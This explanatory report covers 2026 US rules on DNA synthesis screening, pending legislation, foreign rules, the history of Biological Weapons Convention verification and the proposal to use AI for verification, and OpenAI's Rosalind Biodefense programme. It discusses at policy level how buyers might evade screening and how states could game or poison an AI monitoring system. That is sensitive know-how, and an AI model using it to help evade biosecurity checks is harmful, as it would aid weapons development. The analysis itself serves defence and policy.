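The replacement came on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main provisions. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies certified as "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

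- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report concerns that it cannot resolve
- keep records for at least eight years

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers initially had to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A lower threshold covers shorter pieces, but it may produce more false alarms, because a short stretch is more likely to match something harmless by chance.

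The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA itself without sending each sequence to an outside company. Federally funded buyers must get these from certified suppliers too, and the machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised. It may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

NIST, a federal agency that sets technical standards, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. It will also test suppliers and their software by imitating hostile customers. Previously, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Under the new policy, the screening programs will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so suppliers cannot ignore a warning for the sake of a sale.

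A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because compliance affects whether the government pays, an institution that falsely claims to comply also risks liability under the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government.

The government will phase in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. The 2024 framework already made screening a condition of federal money, so *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, overstates the change when it describes a move from voluntary to mandatory screening. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, was more precise when he told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress.

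Endy also doubted whether NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected university biosafety officers to have much more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories.

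The largest gap is that privately funded companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. The policy "encourages" screening of all orders but does not require it. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

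### What partial coverage achieves

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder of biosecurity work, has proposed targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of companies that supply synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

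Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that each of them catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. If buyers chose suppliers at random, the system would catch 72 per cent of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.9). But a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would order from one of them, and the system would miss that order.

Better software could raise the 72 per cent figure to at most 80 per cent, because a fifth of suppliers still would not use it. If every supplier screened with the existing software, the figure would rise to 90 per cent, and inside knowledge of the market would no longer help the buyer. In this example, wider coverage therefore helps more than better detection, at least until most suppliers take part.

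Reporting refused orders also matters, because a refusal that nobody reports only delays a persistent buyer. A buyer who chose suppliers at random and could try again after each refusal would have a 28 per cent chance of success with the first order, 48 per cent by the second and 63 per cent by the third. An FBI investigation after the first refusal might prevent a second order.

Sentinel Bio's targets include "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping hostile buyers uncertain about which suppliers might fill an order. This is hard to combine with certification, because researchers with federal grants must be able to find out which suppliers are certified. Some uncertainty would remain, since uncertified suppliers may still screen. A legal requirement for the whole market would avoid this conflict within the United States, but not for foreign suppliers that sell elsewhere.

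### The request to Congress

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis, according to *Open Letter* (2026) in the biotechnology magazine GEN. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the non-partisan Institute for Progress.

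The signatories asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them. According to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they argued that AI might "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They also wanted suppliers to keep records of what they sell and to whom. These records could help investigators connect orders that look harmless separately, and might deter buyers who know the authorities could trace them.

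Republican Senator Tom Cotton, joined by Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers. NIST would set up a place to test biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing powers for gaps. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, adds that it would cover every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits. The bill allows exemptions for products that are clearly harmless.

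A second bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House of Representatives on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) recorded its referral to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and hoped a combined version would pass early in the next Congress. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the measure.

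The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the combined bill to cover resellers and benchtop manufacturers as well as suppliers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. The frequent reviews matter because a law that fixed today's technical method would soon be out of date. California is considering its own screening requirement, Assembly Bill 1864. Supporters of a federal law prefer one national standard to conflicting state laws, but a state law could still help if Congress does nothing.

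### Rules in other countries

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead suppliers abroad to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without an international agreement. This is plausible for companies that want to sell to American universities. The rules would not affect suppliers with no American customers or, unless Congress acts, those that sell only to privately funded American buyers.

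The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024, which appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Responsible suppliers can follow guidance, but it does not bind those that would rather not screen. In December 2025, the European Commission went further and proposed legal duties for suppliers as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The center also describes a parallel effort in New Zealand.

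China matters more than any of these for worldwide coverage because, according to ChinaTalk, it has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers. Chinese developers also release more of their AI models openly, which leaves those models with fewer safeguards. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States put synthesis screening on the agenda for its AI talks with China. It argues that neither government has a strong reason to refuse, since screening would not require either to slow its AI development.

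The proposal is more realistic than most ideas for cooperation between the two countries. Beyond agreeing on the principle, though, they would have to decide which sequences count as dangerous, and each would have to trust the other to enforce the rules on its own companies. Suppliers would also be wary of sending details of customers' orders to a foreign government, because an order can reveal a valuable drug project.

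ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, could give companies some common rules for screening. The standard covers the production of synthetic genes, including screening, and is voluntary unless a government or customer requires it. A company can also formally meet a standard while using weak screening software. Hopkins therefore recommends combining ISO standards with NIST's tests of what screening programs can detect.

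The BWC does not mention synthesis screening. Alexanian and colleagues treat screening as an effective control measure, and the United States has suggested that AI could improve it under the treaty. A state could reasonably count a screening law among the "necessary measures" that Article IV requires. But the states parties have never agreed that Article IV requires screening, so a state without such a law is not clearly in breach.

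### Other routes and the burden on suppliers

Gronvall told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and someone could take an agent from a laboratory, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters apparently did. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against any pandemic.

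Screening is most relevant to threats that do not exist in nature, because nobody can collect them from the environment or steal stored samples. These are also the threats that AI might add. However, they are the hardest for current software to recognise, since an entirely new design may not resemble anything in a database. The value of screening against AI-designed agents therefore depends heavily on progress in predicting what a DNA sequence does.

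Even supporters of screening have become more cautious. Monrad and colleagues concede that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces. They add that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless suppliers update them. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on screening shorter sequences and on better software, and has started a programme on other points of control, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Its staff say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well, which makes their support for it more credible. They also say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

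Another criticism is that AI companies are asking another industry to deal with a danger they helped create. The new American policy places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The June letter also asked for rules on DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk presents the low cost to AI developers as an advantage of screening. It is a political advantage, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness.

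The DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies both signed the letter. The industry has its own reasons to want a law. Responsible companies already pay for checks that some competitors skip, and a law would make those competitors pay too. But large suppliers can spread the cost over more orders, so small suppliers could find the duties harder to bear. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

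The complaint is more persuasive about keeping screening software up to date than about the basic duty to screen. Suppliers had good reason to check orders long before chatbots existed, and only they can refuse to make a particular piece of DNA. But each improvement in AI design tools may force them to buy or develop new software. It would be fair for AI developers to pay for some of that work and give screening companies early access to new models for testing. The Microsoft study is a useful precedent, since researchers at an AI company found the weakness and helped fix it before describing it publicly.

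A screening law would also be a poor reason for AI companies to relax their own safeguards. Someone who wanted a model's help with a natural bacterium might never order any DNA, so the AI company could be the only one able to notice.

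## Checking compliance, and the proposal to use AI for it

AI companies and DNA suppliers may notice suspicious work, but they cannot establish whether a government is complying with the BWC. That would require verification, which means gathering and judging evidence under rules that states have agreed on. The BWC has never had a verification system. States came close to agreeing on one in 2001 and returned to the subject in 2022. In 2025, the US president proposed using AI to verify compliance.

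Several other activities resemble verification. Confidence-building consists of exchanging information that nobody checks, as states do in their yearly CBM declarations. Transparency is a looser term for voluntary openness, such as inviting foreigners into a laboratory. In 2018 Georgia let experts from other countries tour the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of secret weapons work. The visitors reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful research, but Russia declined to take part and kept making the accusation. The BWC *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends more voluntary transparency but acknowledges that it is "not a substitute for verification".

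An investigation starts from a particular event or suspicion, such as an alleged attack. A verification system normally includes the power to investigate, but it also routinely checks states that nobody suspects. These checks make cheating riskier, and because every participating state undergoes them, a visit does not imply an accusation.

### Why biology is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make, and compare the amounts with a state's records. Biological weapons inspectors have no equivalent method, because living agents reproduce. A state can keep a small culture and grow more when it wants a weapon, so there may be no stockpile to find, and destroying one is weak evidence of compliance.

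The sites are also small and numerous. A weapons programme might occupy part of an ordinary research institute or drug factory, with nothing visible from a satellite. Staff can quickly clean a laboratory before visitors arrive, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out.

Compliance is hard to check mainly because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. Iraq told UN inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam produced animal feed. The fermenters there could have done so, but the plant had made anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, since an observer cannot immediately tell a covert programme from legitimate research.

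Inspectors could not recognise Iraq's biological weapons programme from its equipment, but they eventually exposed it by comparing import records with documents and interviews. Under the BWC's general purpose criterion, inspectors have to establish what the work is for, which they can do only by checking many kinds of evidence against one another. This requires time and access, which the inspectors in Iraq had because the country had lost a war.

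### From VEREX to the rejected protocol

In 1991 the Third Review Conference asked government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking trade and studying satellite images. Others, such as interviews, audits of records and sampling, required access to a site.

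VEREX concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, but that some measures could be useful, especially in combination. Most uses now proposed for AI are faster versions of the off-site measures VEREX examined, so this conclusion applies to them too.

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. The group began work in 1995 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, who by 2001 had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, including biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected breaches. A state with a complaint would no longer have had to go to the Security Council.

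The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because a state could leave its weapons laboratory off the list or disguise the work. He added that visits would expose American biodefence secrets and drug companies' confidential information. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken the export controls it coordinated through the Australia Group.

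Supporters replied that random visits would have made cheating more difficult, even though they were never meant to uncover every secret programme. A state would have had to keep secret work away from its declared sites or make it consistent with false records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already let inspectors into private factories under rules that protected trade secrets. Critics of the United States also noted that it had spent years resisting random visits and was now objecting that the resulting text was too weak.

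The American argument about detection was largely right, but the protocol would still have had value. The existing treaty had no checks at all, and a power to investigate without the Security Council's permission would have been useful even if routine visits had found nothing. The risk to commercial secrets was a stronger objection, because a single visit could reveal a drug company's valuable process. It is unclear whether the draft could have been repaired, because the United States rejected the whole approach. At the Review Conference that December, the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

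The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, but states never formally ended its mandate. When they created the current Working Group in 2022, they specified that doing so did not replace or change that mandate. States that want a binding protocol therefore still have a legal basis for resuming the Ad Hoc Group's work.

### Unchecked declarations and the Ukrainian laboratories

After the protocol failed, the confidence-building measures (CBMs) remained the only regular source of information under the treaty. The Second Review Conference introduced them in 1986, and the Soviet Union began submitting declarations the following year. Its declarations did not mention its weapons programme, which was still running, and other governments had no right to check them.

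By December 2025, states had submitted 117 declarations for that year, the sixth record year in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). Another 72 states parties had submitted nothing. Some lack the staff to complete the forms, so not submitting a declaration is weak evidence that a state is hiding something. The draft recommendations of October 2025 would let states with too few staff report in stages and offer them training and a network of volunteer experts.

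Many declarations are also closed to the public. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, states had submitted 113 declarations when the treaty's secretariat compiled its 2025 report, and 74 of them were restricted. Other governments can read the restricted declarations, but independent researchers cannot check them against what they know.

Before 2022, states had convened only one formal consultative meeting under Article V. They met to consider Cuba's 1997 allegation that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island, and they could not reach a definite conclusion.

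Russia requested the second meeting in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. The United States had funded laboratories there for years under a programme originally set up to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. Russia presented documents it claimed to have captured, and alleged that the laboratories were doing military work. The United States and Ukraine answered that the programme supported disease surveillance and laboratory safety. The UN's disarmament chief had already told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

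The consultative meeting ended in September without agreement on whether Russia's questions had received adequate answers. Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council, where only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

Russia had not proved the allegations, and the ten abstentions suggest that most of the Council found them too weak to pursue. But the outcome also left Ukraine without an independent finding that could have cleared it. According to CBW Events, Russia again pressed in August 2026 for a new CBM under which states would declare their military laboratories abroad.

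### The Working Group's unfinished report

The 2022 Review Conference gave the Working Group seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and 60 working days over four years. The group may consider legally binding measures, but it works by consensus and can only make recommendations. The next Review Conference, or a special conference held earlier, would decide whether to act on them.

The states parties had urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. CBW Events (2025) reports that delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft when the December session closed. They progressed faster in 2026. The chair, Ambassador Meyer, marked passages green once delegates had agreed on them in a formal meeting, and yellow if they had agreed only in informal talks. Together, these passages rose from about 60 to 75 per cent of the text during the February session, and reached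 93.5 per cent in August.

That figure makes agreement look closer than it is, because it measures the amount of text, and the remaining passages include the hardest political choices. Even green text is provisional, because no state has to accept any part of the report until all of them accept the whole. On the first morning in August, delegations objected in the formal meeting to passages they had accepted informally. Meyer later compared the work to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

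The main recommendation on verification is to hold more talks, through a working group on compliance and verification that the 2027 Review Conference would create and that would be open to any state party. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus in favour of this. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a veteran observer of BWC meetings, reports that under an earlier draft the new group would develop concrete measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter breaches. Adopting the report would therefore not create inspections, and negotiating them could take many more years.

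Delegates disagree about what the new group should discuss. Some insist that only legally binding verification can work, while others think voluntary measures could reinforce a binding core. In August the United States questioned the draft's references to legally binding measures, although the same words appear in the 2022 mandate.

The United States also wanted to confine verification to Article I and to Article II, which requires states to destroy any weapons they hold or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted, some because they wanted to cover other prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on transfers, and others because they wanted to cover Article X as well, so that exporting countries would have to account for refusing to sell equipment. The American position would be simpler to implement, but a system that ignored transfers would miss a state that supplied another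 country's weapons programme. Covering Article X would draw inspectors into trade disputes that have little to do with weapons. In August delegates agreed on most of this passage by borrowing wording from Article I.

Iran and Russia have been the most persistent objectors. In August, CBW Events named them as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, when the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Russia mainly wants to keep the consensus rule in the bodies that the report would create, including a scientific advisory mechanism. Others fear this would give every state a veto over routine work. Iran has argued for firmer reporting on peaceful cooperation than the United States would accept. The United States has also raised many objections, including one to letting donors such as the European Union, which is not a state party, pay into a cooperation fund. Both Iran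 and the United States asked for more time to consider a passage on CBMs.

CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) attributes much of the delay to "just a few delegations" and the inertia of past positions. Only a few delegations did object, but some of them raise questions that other states would also have to answer, such as who decides when a new body cannot agree. A verification system that Russia or the United States refused to join would leave out a state with one of the largest biological research sectors.

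The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. At the start of the month delegates had not finished the text. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement the process risked "imploding". Some delegates were already asking privately whether to move part of the work to the Geneva Protocol, under which states could discuss investigations of alleged use without bargaining over Article X. That would not help verify the BWC's ban on making weapons, because the Protocol covers only their use.

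### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to COVID-19, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it found something.

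The announcement still surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted formal verification since 2001. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested that states negotiate it and write it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. His suggestion was less accommodating than it sounded, because the United States had rejected a negotiated agreement in 2001 and Russia would have had a veto over the terms.

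The United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, but it did not submit a working paper to that month's session, and the White House did not publish a plan. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (UNODA, 2025), the event's flyer, advertised a discussion of what AI is and how it could help combat biological weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. Officials of his rank rarely attend BWC meetings, so his presence was some evidence that Washington took the matter seriously.

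DiNanno listed several uses for AI:

- helping states to complete their CBM declarations
- flagging research that might be a problem
- monitoring supply chains
- detecting and investigating attacks
- screening DNA orders

The Trench reports that he raised verification only at the end of his speech, when he called for "new thinking" on measures that might eventually lead to it, and that he did not connect AI to that part. The panel also avoided a question about how to keep confidence in AI-assisted verification from eroding.

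The next public step was even smaller. The United States and Germany held an event in Geneva in August 2026 on AI tools for implementing the treaty. The description UNODA published mentions practical uses in the near term and further opportunities once models are more mature and better data are available, but it does not mention verification.

The US government may also lack the staff for anything more ambitious. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), summarising a Washington Post article, reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and now relies on a handful of people. They include a part-time RAND employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

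Fluegel thinks critics who dwell on the missing details have overlooked a political opportunity. He thinks diplomats should use the president's interest to win American support for the BWC in general, for instance by letting the United States export its AI technology to poorer members as a form of assistance. This was sensible advice in December 2025, and the later German-American event took roughly that approach. But following it means giving up the claim that made the speech remarkable, that AI could verify compliance.

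### What each use could establish

AI could improve the declarations. A model can translate them, compare them from year to year and flag missing answers. It could also help an official with few staff fill in the forms. But a model can't verify a declaration using only what the state has chosen to declare, because a false declaration can be complete and consistent. Checking the Soviet declarations would have required comparing them with outside information.

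A model that reads scientific literature could supply some of that information. It might find a laboratory that appears in published papers but not in a declaration, or notice that a productive group has suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they might be working on a bomb. He was right, but he had no proof. A biology group may stop publishing for other reasons, such as its funding ending or a company buying its results.

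Supply-chain monitoring is more promising because the evidence comes from sellers as well as the suspected state. A model could compare purchases of growth media and equipment with a site's declared work and flag amounts that the work does not explain. The discrepancies in Iraq's imports mattered because inspectors could demand an explanation and check it on site. Without that access, the same discrepancy would justify questioning the state but not a finding of noncompliance. A careful state could also buy through intermediaries or make the materials itself.

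Outbreak analysis could come closest to verification, though it would mainly show whether a release took place. In the early 1990s the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths of 1979. They mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility, which contradicted the official story about contaminated meat. AI could speed up such work and compare genomes for signs of engineering. But Meselson's team had to visit the city, interview families and examine medical evidence. A government that withheld patient records and samples could prevent the same analysis today, however good the software.

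Some of these uses could also support inspectors, for example by helping them choose which records to request. Georgetown Security Studies Review therefore recommends treating AI as an aid to analysts, and never as the judge of whether a state has complied. That limit is right because analysis does not give anyone the legal right to enter a building. A better search tool also would not have settled the dispute over Ukraine, because Russia and the United States already had many of the same documents and disagreed about what they meant.

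### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate AI system would produce mostly false alarms, because weapons programmes are rare. Suppose it monitors 50,000 biological sites worldwide, five of which are secretly making weapons, and flags 90 per cent of the guilty sites and only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Nobody knows the true figures, and these are optimistic about its accuracy.

The system would flag 4.5 guilty sites on average (5 × 0.9), so usually four or five. It would also flag about 500 of the 49,995 innocent ones (49,995 × 0.01). The chance that any particular flagged site is guilty is therefore:

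4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 500) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 per cent

More than 99% of flags would be wrong. Catching more of the guilty sites would hardly change this, because a system that caught all of them would still produce 500 false alarms. For half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent site in 11,000.

If no state were making weapons, the system would still flag about 500 sites. That number would vary by chance, up or down by about 20 from one run to another, which is more than five sites making weapons would change it. No one could therefore tell from the total number of flags whether states were keeping the treaty.

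The system would still be useful for deciding where to look. It would have narrowed 50,000 sites to about 505, including most of the guilty ones. A second test with the same accuracy would leave a manageable list of about four guilty sites and five innocent ones. But the second test would need different evidence, because another model reading the same papers and trade records would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

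Site visits would provide different evidence, but they would need funding. At the OPCW's planned rate of 210 industrial inspections a year, visiting 505 sites would take more than two years. The BWC has no inspectors, so the flags would go to diplomats, who could ask for explanations but not verify them.

The false alarms would also be spread unevenly. A country with 5,000 lawful sites could expect 50 of them, while a country with 20 sites would probably have none. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the imbalance is likely to be worse in practice, because a model has more data on states that publish a great deal. Open and usually wealthy states would attract suspicion while secretive ones escaped it, and governments might respond by publishing less.

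The 90 per cent detection rate would also be very hard to confirm. Historians know of only a few modern weapons programmes, too few to train a model on or to measure its accuracy. Future cheats would study the system and avoid whatever triggered it, so the detection rate would fall while the false alarms continued. Planting invented cases in the data would measure only how well the model finds programmes like the ones the testers imagined.

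Anthropic had a small version of this problem when its check on state-linked institutions mostly flagged ordinary civilian science, but it could keep the institutions' names private. Secrecy would be harder to maintain in a system run for 189 governments, because any member with a grievance could leak a flag and present it as a finding. Russia made its 2022 accusation against Ukraine without any such system, and a list of flagged Ukrainian laboratories, nearly all of them false alarms, would have made the accusation look more scientific.

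### Who would supply and audit the model

The most capable models come from American companies, and China and Russia would have good reason to distrust a compliance assessment made with one of them. American officials would be just as unlikely to accept an assessment made with a Chinese model. The US government can also disrupt access to American models, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. If BWC monitoring had depended on either of the models affected, it would have stopped. Anthropic's terms also exclude users in China, Russia and Iran, so those governments could not have used the model that was being used to assess their compliance.

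The suspicion could also be about unintended bias or inconsistency. A model trained mainly on English-language sources may interpret an American laboratory's paperwork more accurately than an Iranian one's. Its developer might also update it, and a site flagged in March could then pass in April for reasons nobody could explain. Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that hostile users could feed the system false information to hide their own work or incriminate a rival.

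With an open-weight model, every government could run the same version on the same documents and check whether it got the same result, and the treaty's secretariat could keep that version fixed between reviews. But a state with a secret programme could also run the model, and adjust its publications and purchases until the model no longer flagged them. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but states would then have to accept a judgement they could not examine. Governments could share the general method and keep some of the tests private, though they would still have to agree on who would hold the private tests.

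The nuclear test ban offers a more promising arrangement. The organisation in Vienna that monitors for nuclear explosions collects data from stations around the world and sends the data and its own analysis to member states, which decide for themselves what happened. A BWC system could work in the same way, with several AI models from different countries analysing the same records. Governments would be more likely to trust a result that American and Chinese models reached separately. But the records would be harder to interpret than seismic data, because no instrument can measure the purpose of a fermenter, whereas physicists understand the signals from earthquakes and explosions well.

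The auditors too would need to come from several countries, and to see the model's errors as well as its successes. They would have to publish the false-alarm rate, since a government that received a flag without it could easily mistake a one per cent chance of guilt for near certainty. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes giving any flagged state the reasons and time to reply in writing before other states invoke Article V. This would protect innocent states but also give guilty ones time to clean their laboratories.

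The same article suggests a voluntary one-year pilot using only declarations and public information. Its organisers would judge it by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions states resolved, and whether participants found the process fair. The pilot would be cheap and worth trying, and the proposed working group on verification could oversee it. But all of those measures could improve without the system finding a weapons programme. The organisers could test that ability separately by giving the model the records available on Iraq before 1991, mixed with records from countries that had no weapons programme, and checking whether it identified Iraq. They would need a model whose training data did not include the answer, and every current general-purpose model was probably trained on text about Iraq's programme.

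## What AI companies contribute to biodefence

Biodefence protects animals and crops as well as people. It includes watching for outbreaks, developing vaccines and drugs, treating patients and tracing the source of a release. Much of this is ordinary public health, because a hospital needs the same tests and beds whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. AI companies first focused on keeping their models from helping attackers. In 2026 OpenAI also started a programme to supply defenders, on the theory that AI can give them an advantage.

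### When AI favours the defender

OpenAI's plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), assumes that AI's biological abilities will keep spreading. OpenAI therefore wants to help trusted institutions build defences before "less responsible actors" can use similar abilities for harm. Defenders can work openly, and can share and test their results in well-equipped laboratories. Some of their measures, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air, work against almost any airborne disease and would reduce the damage even from a new virus.

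*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises RAND research which concluded that biology currently favours attackers, because a single pathogen that gets past the defences could cause a catastrophe. Defenders' only advantage is better access to tools and knowledge, and that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

AI companies can extend defenders' lead by giving them the best models first, though perhaps only briefly. If open-weight models are only months behind, the head start is shorter than the time it normally takes to develop a vaccine. Defenders would need to use that time for work they can finish before an attack, such as building detection systems and stockpiles and designing vaccines for whole families of viruses.

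Governments must also be able to act on a model's warnings. On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and other data for signs of disease, warned its customers about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Most governments did little for weeks afterwards, even after the danger became public.

Laboratories, factories and hospitals also limit how much AI can contribute, as OpenAI acknowledges in its plan. In January 2020 Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing online. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after 11 months of testing and manufacturing. A model that produced the design instantly would have saved only a few days. AI could make a larger difference by designing a vaccine for a disease that has no good design yet, or by helping to plan and analyse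 trials, but trials would still need volunteers and factories would still have to make the doses.

### Rosalind Biodefense

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a general reasoning model built for the life sciences, which it offers through trusted access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the model handles questions about molecules, proteins, genes and disease better than the company's ordinary models.

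The biodefence programme followed on 29 May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* sets out two routes into it. The first is for developers of defensive tools, who can apply from anywhere in the world if they work for a university, non-profit, government-affiliated body or company with a public purpose. OpenAI pays for their access to the model and helps them launch their tools. The second is for "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved public health or biodefence missions. The announcement does not name the allied governments, and it offers this sponsorship only to developers.

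The intended uses include modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, screening DNA orders, planning a response and developing diagnostic tests, vaccines and drugs. OpenAI's plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, as the US government defines it.

When the programme began, the partners were at different stages:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does, was preparing to test GPT-Rosalind. The Decoder adds that SecureDNA, another screening group, was using it.
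- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for designing nuclear weapons, was examining whether AI tools could help its scientists choose better drug and vaccine candidates.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add the model to a system for engineering proteins, for use in treatments and in "emerging biothreat characterization", meaning the study of how dangerous a new agent might be.
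- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, was getting access for its effort to produce vaccines within 100 days of an outbreak.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported that CEPI was applying the model to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, caused by a strain with no licensed vaccine. The World Health Organization had declared the outbreak an emergency on 17 May.

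OpenAI has since widened access to the model. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, dated 15 October, offers eligible university laboratories sponsored access for life sciences research in general. At the end of that month, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers tests of a newer version's useful abilities, such as medicinal chemistry, and its potential for misuse.

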